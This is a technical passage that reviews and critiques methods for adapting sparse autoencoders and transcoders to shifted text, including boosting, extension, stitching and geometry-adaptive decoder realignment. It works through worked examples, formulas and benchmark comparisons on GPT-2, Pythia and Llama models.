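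Extra features may be unable to capture some of the error. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) split the error of a Gemma 2 9B SAE on ordinary text into a part that a linear map could predict from x and a remainder of about the same size, then trained a new SAE on each. The new SAEs left 54% of the variance unexplained in the predictable part and 59% in the remainder. In the middle layers, the remainder stayed roughly constant as SAEs got wider at a fixed L0, so they suspected that it doesn't consist mainly of missing features. Boosting may work better on shifted text, because more of the error there could come from features that the old SAE never learned.

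### Extended dictionaries and stitching

Koriagin and colleagues compared boosting with two other ways to add 1,024 features. In an extended SAE, only the features added to the dictionary are trained. Stitching copies the most changed features from a fully fine-tuned SAE into the original. Each cell below gives explained variance, with L0 in brackets.

| Method | UN debates | Chemistry | Russian | General text |
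|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 0.693 (56) | 0.571 (47) | 0.455 (57) | 0.719 (50) |
| Boosting | 0.774 (61) | 0.716 (52) | 0.725 (62) | 0.717–0.719 (50–51) |
| Extension | 0.774 (64) | 0.726 (56) | 0.741 (71) | 0.708–0.716 (52) |
| Stitching | 0.703 (57) | 0.590 (49) | 0.505 (60) | 0.702–0.719 (50) |

Extension did better than boosting on chemistry and Russian, but slightly worse on general text. It also used 4 more active features per token on chemistry and 9 more on Russian, which may account for some or all of its lead. On UN debates, boosting with 10 new features per token reached 0.781 at an L0 of 66, slightly better than extension's 0.774 at 64. Koriagin and colleagues didn't report the same test for chemistry or Russian, so it is unclear which method would do better there at an equal L0.

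The two methods are closer than their names suggest. If the old features keep their strengths, an extended SAE has the same reconstruction error to minimise as a residual SAE:

‖x − (x̂ + ê)‖² = ‖e − ê‖²

The difference probably comes from how active features are selected. In an extended SAE with one Top-K rule for all features, a new feature can displace an old one. Koriagin and colleagues suggest that this competition explains the small loss on general text. A residual SAE has its own limit on active features, so its features can't displace the old ones.

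Stitching did much worse on all three domains. The name comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025), where it refers to a different procedure, inserting features from a larger SAE into a smaller one trained for the same model. In GPT-2, features whose directions had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every feature in the smaller SAE tended to improve the reconstruction. More similar features tended to make it worse, because the SAE then represented the same information twice, as in the (8, −3) example. Leask and colleagues solved this by removing the matching old features when they inserted similar new ones.

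The features that Koriagin and colleagues copied came from a fine-tuned version of the same SAE and depended on changes to its other features. Koriagin and colleagues also think the copied features failed to learn new concepts because they had started as features for general text. The poor scores are therefore evidence against copying features out of a fine-tuned SAE, but not against the original form of stitching.

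### Several boosters at once

In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane and colleagues suggested two routes to SAEs that work on many kinds of text. One is to train extremely wide SAEs on varied data, and the other is to find efficient ways to adapt existing SAEs. Boosting offers a version of the second route, because a user can add the outputs of several residual SAEs to the same original:

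x ≈ x̂ + ê₁ + ê₂ + … + ê_N

Koriagin and colleagues tested this with all three of their residual SAEs for Qwen active at once.

| Text | One residual SAE | Three residual SAEs | Extension for three domains | Stitching for three domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN debates | 0.774 (61) | 0.770 (62) | 0.760 (67) | 0.670 (59) |
| Chemistry | 0.716 (52) | 0.711 (54) | 0.712 (61) | 0.510 (51) |
| Russian | 0.725 (62) | 0.714 (66) | 0.720 (81) | 0.503 (62) |

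Combining the residual SAEs lowered explained variance in each domain by 0.004 to 0.011 compared with using that domain's residual SAE alone. On general text, explained variance fell from about 0.719 to between 0.712 and 0.715. The paper gives three slightly different values for the same combination on general text, so differences of about 0.003 are probably too small to interpret. Stitching features from all three domains made the SAE worse on UN debates and chemistry than it had been with no adaptation.

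These three domains have little in common, which makes the test fairly easy. Each residual SAE learns to correct the original SAE independently of the others, so two of them could correct the same error. A Russian chemistry paper might activate both the Russian and the chemistry features. Closely related languages could cause the same problem. When Koriagin and colleagues plotted the features from all their residual SAEs, the Russian features lay next to the Polish ones and the Italian next to the Portuguese.

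Training each residual SAE on the error left by the previous ones would keep them from correcting the same error twice, but removing an earlier SAE would then affect the rest. A simpler precaution is to activate only the residual SAE that matches the text, if the user knows what kind of text it is.

### Whether people can label the new features

Koriagin and colleagues scored labels for all 1,024 chemistry features on chemistry text and for 1,024 random features of the original SAE on general text. The chemistry features had an average detection score of 0.75, compared with 0.67 for the original features. On the fuzzing test, the averages were 0.68 and 0.64.

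With this many features, the differences are too large to be sampling noise. But Koriagin and colleagues tested the two groups on different text, and the chemistry test may have been easier. Scoring both groups on chemistry text would be fairer.

The new features were also less similar in direction to the original features than features from extension or stitching were. For example, one new feature was for oxygen in chemical contexts, and the original features closest to it concerned numerical thresholds, people's names and phrases about risk. Koriagin and colleagues take low similarity as evidence that boosting finds new information.

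This is reasonable, but low similarity doesn't prove that the *concept* is new to the SAE, because the new features are trained only on what the old features fail to reconstruct. In the example with x = (4, −3), the concept's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with an old feature, but the new feature's direction has a similarity of zero with that old feature.

Boosting also doesn't correct the old labels. On Russian text, an average of 57 of the 62 active features come from the original SAE, which learned them from mostly English web pages. A feature whose label is misleading on Russian text before boosting will still be active on the same tokens afterwards. Anyone who explains a prediction with a boosted SAE should therefore check the old features' labels on the new text as well as label the new features.

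### Too little training

The main danger is stopping training too early. Koriagin and colleagues found that residual SAEs trained on fewer than 100 million tokens could lower explained variance on general text by up to 31%. Their other percentages are relative, so this probably means a fall from 0.719 to about 0.50, which is as bad as the forgetting caused by full fine-tuning. They attribute the damage to poorly defined features. Such features presumably activate on general text and add unnecessary corrections.

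The paper gives inconsistent thresholds for how much training is enough. The main text describes training on fewer than 100 million tokens as risky and reports minimal interference only after 200 million, but the caption of the corresponding figure puts the risky range below 50 million. The figure covers only UN debates, and other domains may need more or less training, so 200 million is the safer target.

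Lim and colleagues trained their boosting baseline on 100 million tokens, a tenth of the original amount, so their comparison may understate what boosting can do. The forum experiment used at most 10 million tokens per subject. It measured the model's loss only on the textbooks, so it could have missed an increase in loss on general text, although the new features were rarely active on that text.

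Many specialised collections are much smaller than 200 million tokens. Repeating the text might help. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov found in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* that an SAE's quality depends mainly on how many different activations it is trained on. Once there were enough, training repeatedly on stored activations worked about as well as using fresh ones. However, they studied ordinary SAEs, and a small collection may not contain enough variety. Another option is to retrieve similar passages from a larger collection, as Muhamed and colleagues did for fine-tuning.

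The user should also track explained variance and L0 on a sample of general text, because a good score on the new domain doesn't show that training has gone on long enough. If the residual SAE still worsens these measures on general text, the user can switch it off for that text, which leaves exactly the original SAE.

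## Realigning the dictionary without training

The Geometry-Adaptive Explainer (GAE) of Lim and colleagues needs about 2,000 activations and no gradient training, whereas a residual SAE probably needs 200 million tokens of new text before it is safe to use. GAE keeps the old encoder, so the same features are active at the same strengths, and computes a new decoder direction for each feature. It targets misaligned directions, the second of the two causes of failure, by moving the dictionary's main subspace onto the active subspace of the shifted text.

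### The procedure

The November 2026 version of the method has five steps:

1. Run the language model on unlabelled shifted text and record its activations x, together with the feature strengths z that the old encoder computes. Lim and colleagues used 2,000 prompts to estimate the active subspace and 2,048 activations to refit the decoder. For a transcoder, x is the MLP's output, because that is what the decoder has to reconstruct.
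2. Average x xᵀ over the sample to get the second-moment matrix M. Its top r eigenvectors, written as the columns of U_shift, span the active subspace.
3. Rotate the decoder onto that subspace.
4. Refit the rotated decoder to the sample by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large changes.
5. Score the rotated and refitted decoders on held-out shifted prompts and keep the better one.

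The held-out prompts also determine r and the two penalty weights in step 4.

### Rotating the decoder

The columns of U_dec are the top r left singular vectors of W_dec, which span the subspace that the dictionary mainly covers. The rotated dictionary has the form

W_rot = U_shift T U_decᵀ W_dec, where TᵀT = I

Reading from the right, U_decᵀ W_dec gives each feature's r coordinates in the dictionary's main subspace, T rotates or reflects those coordinates, and U_shift places the result in the active subspace. The faithfulness gap is then zero for every possible T, apart from errors in estimating the subspace. GAE picks the T that keeps W_rot closest to W_dec, which is known as the orthogonal Procrustes problem. It has an exact solution:

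G = U_decᵀ W_dec W_decᵀ U_shift = P Σ Qᵀ, and T = Q Pᵀ

The singular value decomposition of G is P Σ Qᵀ. The formula works because T affects the squared distance between the two dictionaries only through the term −2 tr(GT), and this choice of T maximises the trace.

The rotation preserves the dot products between features within the dictionary's main subspace. It discards any part of a feature outside that subspace, which Lim and colleagues list as a limitation.

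Realignment can go wrong, as in the three-feature dictionary from the first section. With r = 1, its main direction is (0.6, 0.8), and the three features have coordinates 0.6, 0.8 and 1 along it. Suppose the shifted activations all point along (0.8, −0.6), as (4, −3) does. With T = 1, the features' new directions are (0.48, −0.36), (0.64, −0.48) and (0.8, −0.6). The encoder still activates feature 1 at strength 4, so the reconstruction of (4, −3) is (1.92, −1.44). The squared error falls from 9 to 6.76.

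But T = −1 is an equally good solution to the Procrustes step, because the old and new lines are perpendicular and G is zero. It would reverse every feature's direction and raise the error to 54.76. The Procrustes step compares the old dictionary with the active subspace and ignores the feature strengths, so it does little to determine T when the two subspaces barely overlap.

### Refitting by ridge regression

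The refit does use the feature strengths. It chooses W and a bias b to minimise

average of ‖x − W z − b‖² + λ_geom ‖(I − Π) W‖_F² + λ_pres ‖W − W_rot‖_F²

where Π = U_shift U_shiftᵀ projects onto the active subspace. The first penalty discourages directions that leave the subspace, and the second discourages moving away from the rotated dictionary. The solution is

W_refit = Π C B⁻¹ + (I − Π) C (B + λ_geom I)⁻¹

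B = Cov(z, z) + λ_pres I

C = Cov(x, z) + λ_pres W_rot

The bias is x̄ − W_refit z̄, where the bars denote averages over the sample.

With a single feature, these matrices reduce to ordinary numbers. Suppose its strength has a variance of 1, λ_pres is 0.2 and λ_geom is 0.1. Along one direction inside the active subspace, the feature's covariance with the activation is 2 and its rotated weight is 1. The refitted weight is

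(2 + 0.2 × 1) / (1 + 0.2) = 1.83

Least squares alone would give 2, and the penalty pulls this slightly towards 1. Along a direction outside the subspace, suppose the covariance is 0.5. The rotated weight there is 0 and the two penalties add up to 0.3, so the refitted weight is

0.5 / (1 + 0.3) = 0.38

Least squares would give 0.5. The refit therefore lets features leave the active subspace if the data support it, and the faithfulness gap is no longer exactly zero.

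The refit is less accurate for rare features. Suppose another feature has the same relationship to the activations but is active on only 1% of tokens, at strength 1. Its variance is about 0.01, and its covariances are 0.02 and 0.005. The refitted weights are then 1.05 inside the subspace and 0.02 outside it, compared with least-squares values of 2 and 0.5. The feature stays close to where the rotation put it and loses almost all of its component outside the subspace. Stronger activations reduce this problem, since at strength 10 the variance would be about 1 again.

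A feature that is never active in the sample keeps its rotated direction. This could affect many features, because a GPT-2 dictionary has 24,576 of them and the refit uses 2,048 activations. A concept that appears on one token in 10,000 has about an 18% chance of appearing in a random sample of that size.

In the three-feature example, a refit with very small penalties gives feature 1 the direction (1, −0.75) and reconstructs the shifted activations almost perfectly. Feature 3 is inactive on them, so it keeps the rotated direction (0.8, −0.6). On the familiar activation (3, 4), the encoder activates feature 3 at strength 5, and the reconstruction is now (4, −3), which raises the squared error from 0 to 50. A user can avoid this error by keeping the old decoder for the old text, which is easy because both decoders use the same encoder. The test that Lim and colleagues ran on training text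 doesn't measure this forgetting, because they first adapted the decoder to a sample of that text.

### What the guarantee covers

Lim and colleagues prove that the rotation reduces projection loss, the part of the activations that a subspace misses. If the sample gives the active subspace exactly, then

L(Π_rot) ≤ L(Π_train) − (γ_shift / 2) Δ²

Here Δ is the distance between the active subspaces of the training text and the shifted text, and γ_shift is the eigengap of the shifted text. In the earlier example of a 30-degree rotation, the guaranteed improvement equals the entire excess loss. In the toy network, the actual improvement exceeded the guaranteed minimum at all 11 levels of shift.

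The starting point in this theorem is the active subspace of the training text, although the same argument works for the dictionary's own subspace. A corollary limits the gap that remains after the refit:

gap ≤ ε + 2‖R‖_F / ((λ_pres + λ_geom) s)

ε is the error in the estimated subspace. R is the part of the covariance between activations and feature strengths that lies outside that subspace, and s is the r-th singular value of the part of the decoder inside it. Stronger penalties make the bound smaller, as long as they don't also shrink s. Neither result guarantees a better sparse reconstruction, or that the top features will account for more of a prediction.

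### Rotation and refitting tested separately

Lim and colleagues tested each step on the GPT-2 transcoder with prompts from HaluEval. They used r = 32, which makes the largest possible gap 8. The unadapted transcoder had a gap of 7.63, meaning that the two subspaces overlapped by only 9%. Its normalised comprehensiveness was 0.74.

Rotation alone reduced the gap to 0 but lowered normalised comprehensiveness to 0.44. Refitting alone raised comprehensiveness to 0.85, and doing both raised it to 0.96. Doing both left a gap of 1.59, an overlap of 96%.

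Lim and colleagues attribute the drop after rotation to the lost pairing between encoder and decoder. A feature still activates on the same text, but its new direction may not suit that text. An overlap of 9% also gives the Procrustes step little information to work with, much as in the example where T could be either 1 or −1.

It is less clear why rotation helps when a refit follows it. The rank hardly matters for this transcoder. Even r = 1, which puts every rotated feature on a single line, gave a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.951. A rank-1 dictionary contains almost no information about individual features, so the refit must supply nearly all of it. This counts against the explanation that rotation helps by starting the refit in the right subspace. Rotation may help mainly because it stops the penalty from pulling features back towards their old directions. A refit with a penalty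 towards zero, and no rotation, would test this.

Some of the gain may also be unrelated to the shift. The full method raised this transcoder's score by about 0.22 on HaluEval and by about 0.10 on held-out training text. The Pythia transcoder's score likewise rose from 0.746 to 0.820 on its own training text. Lim and colleagues think that GAE captures the geometry of each sample, even when the sample comes from the training distribution. Alternatively, refitting the decoder may raise this score on almost any text.

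### Most of the SAE results use rotation alone

The ablation suggests that the rotated decoder should always be refitted before use. Yet four of the six main SAE settings (all three for GPT-2 and one of the three for Pythia-1.4B) use it without refitting. All six transcoder settings use the refit.

The rank may explain the difference. The GPT-2 SAEs use r = 512, which is two-thirds of the model's 768 dimensions. Any two subspaces of that size share at least 256 dimensions, so their overlap is at least 50%, whereas two subspaces at r = 32 can be completely perpendicular. The greater overlap gives the Procrustes step much more information for choosing T. The rotation also discards less of each feature at the higher rank.

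Validation may also have rejected the refit because it overfits. Lim and colleagues warn that the refit can follow noise in a small sample, and they added a way to blend the two decoders for this reason:

W = α W_rot + (1 − α) W_refit

They tried only α = 0 and α = 1, so they never tested an actual blend. Overfitting alone doesn't explain why they kept the refit for the transcoders, since these have as many features as the SAEs and used the same number of activations.

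The evidence for the refit comes mostly from transcoders, and the ablation doesn't show what either step contributes to an SAE. In the theory, a few directions carry most of the energy, which fits poorly with a subspace of 512 dimensions out of 768. Anyone using GAE on an SAE also has to choose the decoder by validating on their own text, because the best choice for one dictionary can be harmful for another.

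### Choosing the rank, sample size and penalties

The best settings varied widely even among the transcoders:

| Transcoder and text | r | λ_geom | λ_pres |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, later web text | 8 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| GPT-2, financial filings | 4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| GPT-2, hallucination prompts | 32 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Pythia-1.4B, later web text | 64 | 20 | 1 |
| Pythia-1.4B, financial filings | 64 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
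| Pythia-1.4B, hallucination prompts | 64 | 15 | 2 |

The one-feature example used the weights from the third row. With those from the last row, the refitted weights would be 1.33 inside the subspace and 0.03 outside it, so the refit would follow the data much less. For GPT-2 on filings, the rank is 4, so the directions of all features that were silent in the sample lie in the same four-dimensional subspace. This leaves little room for thousands of features to have distinct effects.

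On HaluEval, raising the GPT-2 transcoder's rank from 32 to 128 barely changed normalised comprehensiveness (0.963 to 0.954) but increased the size of the cross-entropy change from 0.0014 to 0.0058. For the GPT-2 SAE, a rank of 256 gave the highest normalised comprehensiveness (1.412) and a rank of 640 gave the smallest cross-entropy change (0.0049). However, the main results for the same SAE and prompts show a smaller change, 0.0017, at a rank of 512. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, so differences of a few thousandths are a poor basis for choosing a rank.

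The effect of sample size is also irregular. These are the results for the GPT-2 transcoder on HaluEval:

| Activations | Normalised comprehensiveness | Size of cross-entropy change |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.034 | 0.0383 |
| 2,048 | 0.963 | 0.0014 |
| 4,096 | 0.967 | 0.0121 |
| 8,192 | 0.966 | 0.0018 |
| 16,384 | 0.966 | 0.0017 |

A sample of 512 is too small. Doubling the sample from 2,048 to 4,096 increased the change in cross-entropy nearly ninefold, and doubling it again reversed the increase. More data shouldn't make an estimate worse, so chance probably plays a part. A user can check this by repeating the adaptation with several samples of the same size.

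Lim and colleagues chose the settings separately for each model and kind of text, using normalised comprehensiveness and cross-entropy change on held-out prompts. They then reported the same two measures on 1,000 different prompts. Keeping the prompts separate prevents the most direct kind of overfitting, but the search still favours settings that do well on these particular measures, and a higher normalised comprehensiveness isn't always better. The search can also be large. For transcoders, the grid has seven ranks, five values of λ_geom and four positive values of λ_pres, which makes 140 possible refits. (The grid includes λ_pres = 0 as well, but the refit needs a positive value when there are more features than activations.)

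### Cost

One adaptation takes 0.5 seconds for GPT-2 and 2.9 seconds for Pythia-1.4B. For a public SAE with 131,072 features on Llama-3.1-8B, it takes about 30 seconds and 28 GB of memory on one RTX A6000 graphics card. The Llama figure covers a single rank and excludes the search for good settings. M and its eigenvectors can be reused for every rank during a search, but a new decoder has to be computed and scored each time.

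Fine-tuning the same Llama SAE on about 200,000 activations took 5 hours and 25 minutes, roughly 650 times as long. This comparison probably exaggerates the advantage, because a more efficient setup could probably fine-tune the Llama SAE much faster. The Llama run processed about 10 tokens per second, whereas the Pythia run processed 5 million tokens in about 12 minutes, or nearly 7,000 per second. Llama has about six times as many parameters and its dictionary has four times as many entries, but these differences can't account for a 700-fold gap in speed.

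For larger models, the time needed to build M and find its eigenvectors grows as N d² + d³, where N is the number of activations and d the number of dimensions. The refit is also limited by the size of the matrix B, which has a row and a column for every feature. For the Llama SAE, B would have 17 billion entries and take up about 69 GB at 32-bit precision. An implementation can avoid building B because it is a multiple of the identity plus a matrix of rank below N. The Woodbury identity, a standard formula for inverting such matrices, replaces the large inverse with an N × N one.

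### Older alignment methods

Researchers in computer vision had already used simple geometry to adapt classifiers to new images. Fernando, Habrard and colleagues (2014), in *Subspace Alignment For Domain Adaptation*, considered cases such as a classifier that learned from photographs taken with one kind of camera and then has to label images from a webcam. Their method finds the main subspace of each set of images, with bases X_S and X_T, and chooses a matrix A to minimise

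‖X_S A − X_T‖_F²

The solution, A = X_Sᵀ X_T, resembles GAE's rotation T but doesn't have to be a rotation. If two matching directions are at an angle θ, A multiplies lengths along them by cos θ, which halves them at 60 degrees and reduces them to zero at 90 degrees. T preserves lengths at any angle.

CORAL, from Sun, Feng and Saenko's *Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation* (2015), matches the covariance of the old data to that of the new. As *Heterogeneous Domain Adaptation and Equipment Matching* (2023) describes it, the method first whitens the old data, removing correlations and giving every direction the same variance, and then gives the whitened data the covariance of the new data. This can change the angles between features because it stretches some directions more than others.

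Lim and colleagues adapted both methods by keeping the encoder and transforming only the decoder. They also tried principal component analysis (PCA), which drops the SAE's features and uses the main directions of the shifted activations instead. The results for the Pythia-1.4B SAE on later web text were:

| Method | Size of cross-entropy change | Normalised comprehensiveness | nAOPC |
|---|---|---|---|
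| Unadapted SAE | 0.0216 | 1.536 | 0.962 |
| GAE | 0.0207 | 1.677 | 0.985 |
| Subspace alignment | 0.1301 | 1.090 | 0.841 |
| PCA | 0.1324 | 0.978 | 0.959 |
| CORAL | 0.1722 | 1.247 | 0.953 |

The three older methods, subspace alignment, CORAL and PCA, all made the cross-entropy change six to eight times as large as it was without adaptation. Researchers designed subspace alignment and CORAL for classifiers, which only need to keep the classes apart, whereas a decoder has to reproduce the activation itself. PCA does reconstruct the activation, but from only r directions, so it loses everything outside them. GAE reduced the cross-entropy change, but by only 0.0009.

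The PCA result is also evidence against the claim that closing the faithfulness gap is enough. PCA uses the active subspace itself, so its gap is zero by definition and its projection loss is the lowest possible for that rank. It still disturbed the model's predictions far more than the unadapted SAE did. A small gap is not necessary for improvement either. Ordinary fine-tuning left angles of 40 to 90 degrees between the GPT-2 transcoder's main subspace and the active one, yet it reduced the cross-entropy change on filings from 0.0201 to 0.0047.

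*Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) identifies CORAL's use of only second-order statistics as a limitation, and it also applies to GAE's rotation. For example, the matrix M is the same whether half of the activations are (1, 0) and half (0, 1), or half are (0.71, 0.71) and half (0.71, −0.71), although the natural features are completely different. The subspace that the activations occupy can be determined from M, but not where the individual features lie within it. GAE takes that information from the old dictionary and, if it performs the refit, from the feature strengths.

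### A frozen encoder can't supply a missing feature

The decoder receives only the feature strengths z, so it must give the same reconstruction to any two activations with the same strengths. Whatever the decoder, the average squared error is at least

E‖x − E[x | z]‖²

where E[x | z] is the average of all activations that share the strengths z. Suppose two chemical compounds activate the same general chemistry features equally strongly. No choice of decoder directions can then distinguish them. A new direction can make the reconstruction closer to the average compound in the new text, which improves explained variance without telling the user which compound the model is processing.

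Kantamneni and colleagues studied a feature for living rooms whose strength is zero on the French phrase for a living room. Its direction therefore has no effect on that phrase, and GAE can't make the feature useful for French text. Realignment doesn't change feature strengths, so any classifier that uses them gives the same answers before and after.

Boosting, retraining and fine-tuning can all learn new encoder weights, so in principle they can repair this kind of failure. Lim and colleagues suggest adapting the encoder as future work. GAE keeps every feature active on the same tokens, which is its main advantage for a user with existing labels, and adapting the encoder would lose that advantage.

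### Whether a moved feature keeps its meaning

A label usually describes the passages on which a feature activates. GAE changes the feature's effect but not these passages, so the detection and fuzzing tests give the same score before and after realignment. Suppose a feature labelled "capital cities" is also active on the addresses at the top of financial filings. Refitting on filings would turn its direction towards whatever the model represents at those addresses. The label would still describe where the feature is active on web pages, but removing the feature would now remove information about addresses.

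Lim and colleagues used direct logit attribution to test whether features keep their effect. This measure multiplies a feature's strength by the dot product of its decoder direction and a possible next token's output vector. It estimates how strongly the feature promotes that token, ignoring any effect that passes through later layers. On a prompt where GPT-2 predicts "American", they took the transcoder's top three features and compared their average effect on 20 nationalities with that on 10 unrelated tokens. The total difference was −0.55 with the old decoder and +1.39 with GAE, so the features promoted nationalities more than unrelated tokens only with GAE. The difference also rose from 1.00 to 4.51 on a prompt where the next word is a first name, and from 0.54 to 0.99 where it is a profession.

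Single prompts can be unrepresentative, and the scores for whole concepts changed much less:

| Concept | Old decoder | Rotation alone | GAE | 95% interval for GAE's increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | 1.31 | 1.24 | 1.39 | 0.03 to 0.13 |
| First name | 1.68 | 1.57 | 1.72 | 0.01 to 0.08 |
| Profession | 1.18 | 1.10 | 1.27 | 0.04 to 0.15 |

These results are evidence that GAE doesn't scramble the features' effects on common kinds of word, but weaker evidence that each feature keeps its meaning. The test may miss serious damage, because rotation alone lowered the scores by only 5% to 7% but cut normalised comprehensiveness by 40% in the ablation. It also covers three concepts that are frequent in ordinary text, whereas the refit is most likely to go wrong for features that are rare in the sample.

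Other work gives reasons to test individual features rather than rely on good overall scores. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs whose decoder directions could move only slightly from their random starting points were competitive on several evaluations, even though such directions are unlikely to match meaningful features except by chance. Recovery can also depend on the model. Gupte and colleagues found lasting damage to single features in Pythia-160M after fine-tuning the SAE, but this damage did not appear in Gemma-2-2B.

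A user can first compute the cosine similarity between each feature's old and new directions. Features whose directions have changed a lot need their effects checked again, for example by removing them on held-out shifted text and comparing the tokens whose probabilities change with those that changed under the old decoder. For features that never activated in the adaptation sample, the old direction may be safer, because the new one comes entirely from the rotation.

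## Comparing the strategies and choosing one

Lim and colleagues tested realignment against retraining, fine-tuning and boosting on the same models and shifted text. Realignment scored best in almost every case. However, the other methods were tested under less favourable conditions, and by the main measure there was often no loss to repair, so the ranking is only a rough guide to choosing a method.

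### The head-to-head test

Lim and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and for layer 15 of Pythia-1.4B. They applied these four dictionaries to later web text (FineWeb), financial filings and the hallucination prompts of HaluEval, which makes 12 settings. In each setting, they compared realignment with the unadapted dictionary and five alternatives:

- fine-tuning on 5 million tokens of the new text
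- retraining from scratch on 100 million tokens of the new text
- boosting with 100 million tokens of the new text
- retraining on 100 million tokens that the language model generated itself
- tilted training, which gives difficult examples more weight. Lim and colleagues used it on the original training text, so this dictionary never saw the new text.

The tables give the SAE results, with normalised comprehensiveness in each cell and the size of the cross-entropy change in brackets. A smaller cross-entropy change is better. Lim and colleagues treat higher comprehensiveness as better, although that is doubtful for scores above 1.

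| GPT-2 SAE | Later web text | Financial filings | Hallucination prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 0.796 (0.0185) | 0.667 (0.0089) | 1.134 (0.0406) |
| Tilted training | 0.790 (0.0183) | 0.682 (0.0145) | 0.987 (0.0401) |
| Fine-tuning | 0.802 (0.0015) | 0.687 (0.0068) | 1.155 (0.0218) |
| Retraining | 0.856 (0.0375) | 0.797 (0.0065) | 1.276 (0.0300) |
| Boosting | 0.786 (0.0120) | 0.650 (0.0098) | 1.243 (0.0448) |
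| Model's own text | 0.760 (0.0262) | 0.683 (0.0074) | 1.082 (0.0278) |
| Realignment | 0.871 (0.0011) | 0.809 (0.0037) | 1.303 (0.0017) |

| Pythia-1.4B SAE | Later web text | Financial filings | Hallucination prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 1.536 (0.0216) | 1.690 (0.0170) | 1.425 (0.0252) |
| Tilted training | 1.486 (0.0237) | 1.787 (0.0167) | 1.762 (0.0292) |
| Fine-tuning | 1.618 (0.0216) | 1.832 (0.0131) | 1.880 (0.0174) |
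| Retraining | 1.681 (0.0563) | 1.848 (0.0261) | 1.855 (0.0209) |
| Boosting | 1.451 (0.0211) | 1.598 (0.0152) | 1.830 (0.0166) |
| Model's own text | 1.642 (0.0307) | 1.769 (0.0205) | 1.678 (0.0514) |
| Realignment | 1.677 (0.0207) | 1.946 (0.0098) | 1.885 (0.0163) |

For GPT-2, realignment scored best in every column. Its advantage was clearest on the hallucination prompts, where it reduced the cross-entropy change from 0.0406 to 0.0017, while fine-tuning, the next best method, reduced it only to 0.0218. On later web text, fine-tuning did almost as well.

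For Pythia, several methods perform similarly. Retraining had slightly higher comprehensiveness than realignment on the web text, but it more than doubled the cross-entropy change there, from 0.0216 to 0.0563. A user who looked only at comprehensiveness would choose the retrained SAE, even though it disturbs the model's predictions more than the unadapted SAE does.

Boosting did worst on the GPT-2 SAE. On the filings, it was worse than no adaptation by both measures. The way comprehensiveness is measured may explain part of this, because the test always removes 32 features and boosting adds active ones. If 64 features contribute equally to a prediction, removing 32 takes away half of the effect. If boosting spreads the same effect over 69 features, removing 32 takes away only 46%. But this can't explain why the cross-entropy change also grew on the filings and the hallucination prompts.

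### Results for transcoders

Realignment also had the highest comprehensiveness in all six transcoder settings and the smallest cross-entropy change in five. In the sixth, Pythia on later web text, fine-tuning's change was slightly smaller (0.0264 compared with 0.0269).

Boosting worked much better here than it did for SAEs. It raised comprehensiveness in all six settings and came second to realignment in five of them. On the filings, for example, boosting raised the GPT-2 transcoder's score from 1.025 to 1.542, while realignment raised it to 1.618.

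Retraining failed badly in one setting, the hallucination prompts, where it lowered the GPT-2 transcoder's comprehensiveness from 0.737 to 0.528 and increased the cross-entropy change from 0.0473 to 0.2763. Fine-tuning on the same prompts also lowered comprehensiveness, to 0.579, but it reduced the cross-entropy change to 0.0105.

Counting the settings in which each method improved on the unadapted dictionary gives a simpler picture than the individual scores:

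| Method | New text used | Time for Pythia-1.4B | Smaller cross-entropy change | Higher comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realignment | about 2,000 activations | 2.9 seconds | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Fine-tuning | 5 million tokens | 12 minutes | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Boosting | 100 million tokens | 4 hours | 9 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Retraining | 100 million tokens | 4 hours | 6 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
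| Model's own text | none | 4 hours | 6 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Tilted training | none | – | 7 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

Fine-tuning did well for its cost. It used a twentieth as much text as retraining or boosting, and it never increased the cross-entropy change. (The twelfth setting was a tie.)

### One test on a larger model

Lim and colleagues also tried a public SAE with 131,072 features for Llama-3.1-8B, using only the hallucination prompts. Realignment did better than the unadapted SAE, fine-tuning and boosting on all the measures they reported, but it changed little:

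| Llama-3.1-8B SAE | Unadapted | Realigned |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised comprehensiveness | 0.7892 | 0.7936 |
| nAOPC | 0.5719 | 0.5972 |
| Size of cross-entropy change | 0.0652 | 0.0602 |

Realignment reduced the cross-entropy change by only 8% on the larger SAE, compared with 96% on the GPT-2 SAE for the same kind of prompt, and the other methods tested did worse. Fine-tuning also had only about 200,000 activations, a twenty-fifth as many as for the smaller models. The test shows that realignment can run on a larger SAE, but it is weak evidence that the large gains on GPT-2 extend to larger SAEs.

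### Unequal training

Boosting can probably do better than these results show, because Lim and colleagues used only a tenth as much training as Koriagin and colleagues. Training a residual SAE minimises reconstruction error on the new text, so the larger cross-entropy change on that text in the GPT-2 results suggests that the SAE needed more training.

Retraining may have suffered from the same problem. It increased the cross-entropy change in half of the settings, including three of the four with later web text, even though the retraining used that kind of text. Lim and colleagues suggest that retraining on new text can distort the pretrained features, but a dictionary trained from scratch has none. If the original dictionaries were trained on much more than 100 million tokens, that difference would be a simpler explanation.

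This is plausible because the differences between methods are small. If zeroing the activations adds 10 to the model's loss, the shortfall that Ghosh and colleagues found with 50 million tokens instead of 500 million is 0.02 in cross-entropy, about the size of most differences between methods here.

HaluEval is also too small to supply 100 million different tokens. According to the documentation of EvalScope, a tool for running benchmarks, its 30,000 task prompts average 4,832 characters. That makes 145 million characters, or roughly 36 million tokens at four characters each. Much of this is repeated instructions, which for each task can't be longer than its shortest prompt. Subtracting that length from every prompt leaves 39 million characters, or about 10 million tokens, so HaluEval's prompts contain between 10 and 36 million tokens of distinct text. The benchmark's other 5,000 examples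 add little, since Li and colleagues limited ChatGPT's answers to 256 tokens each.

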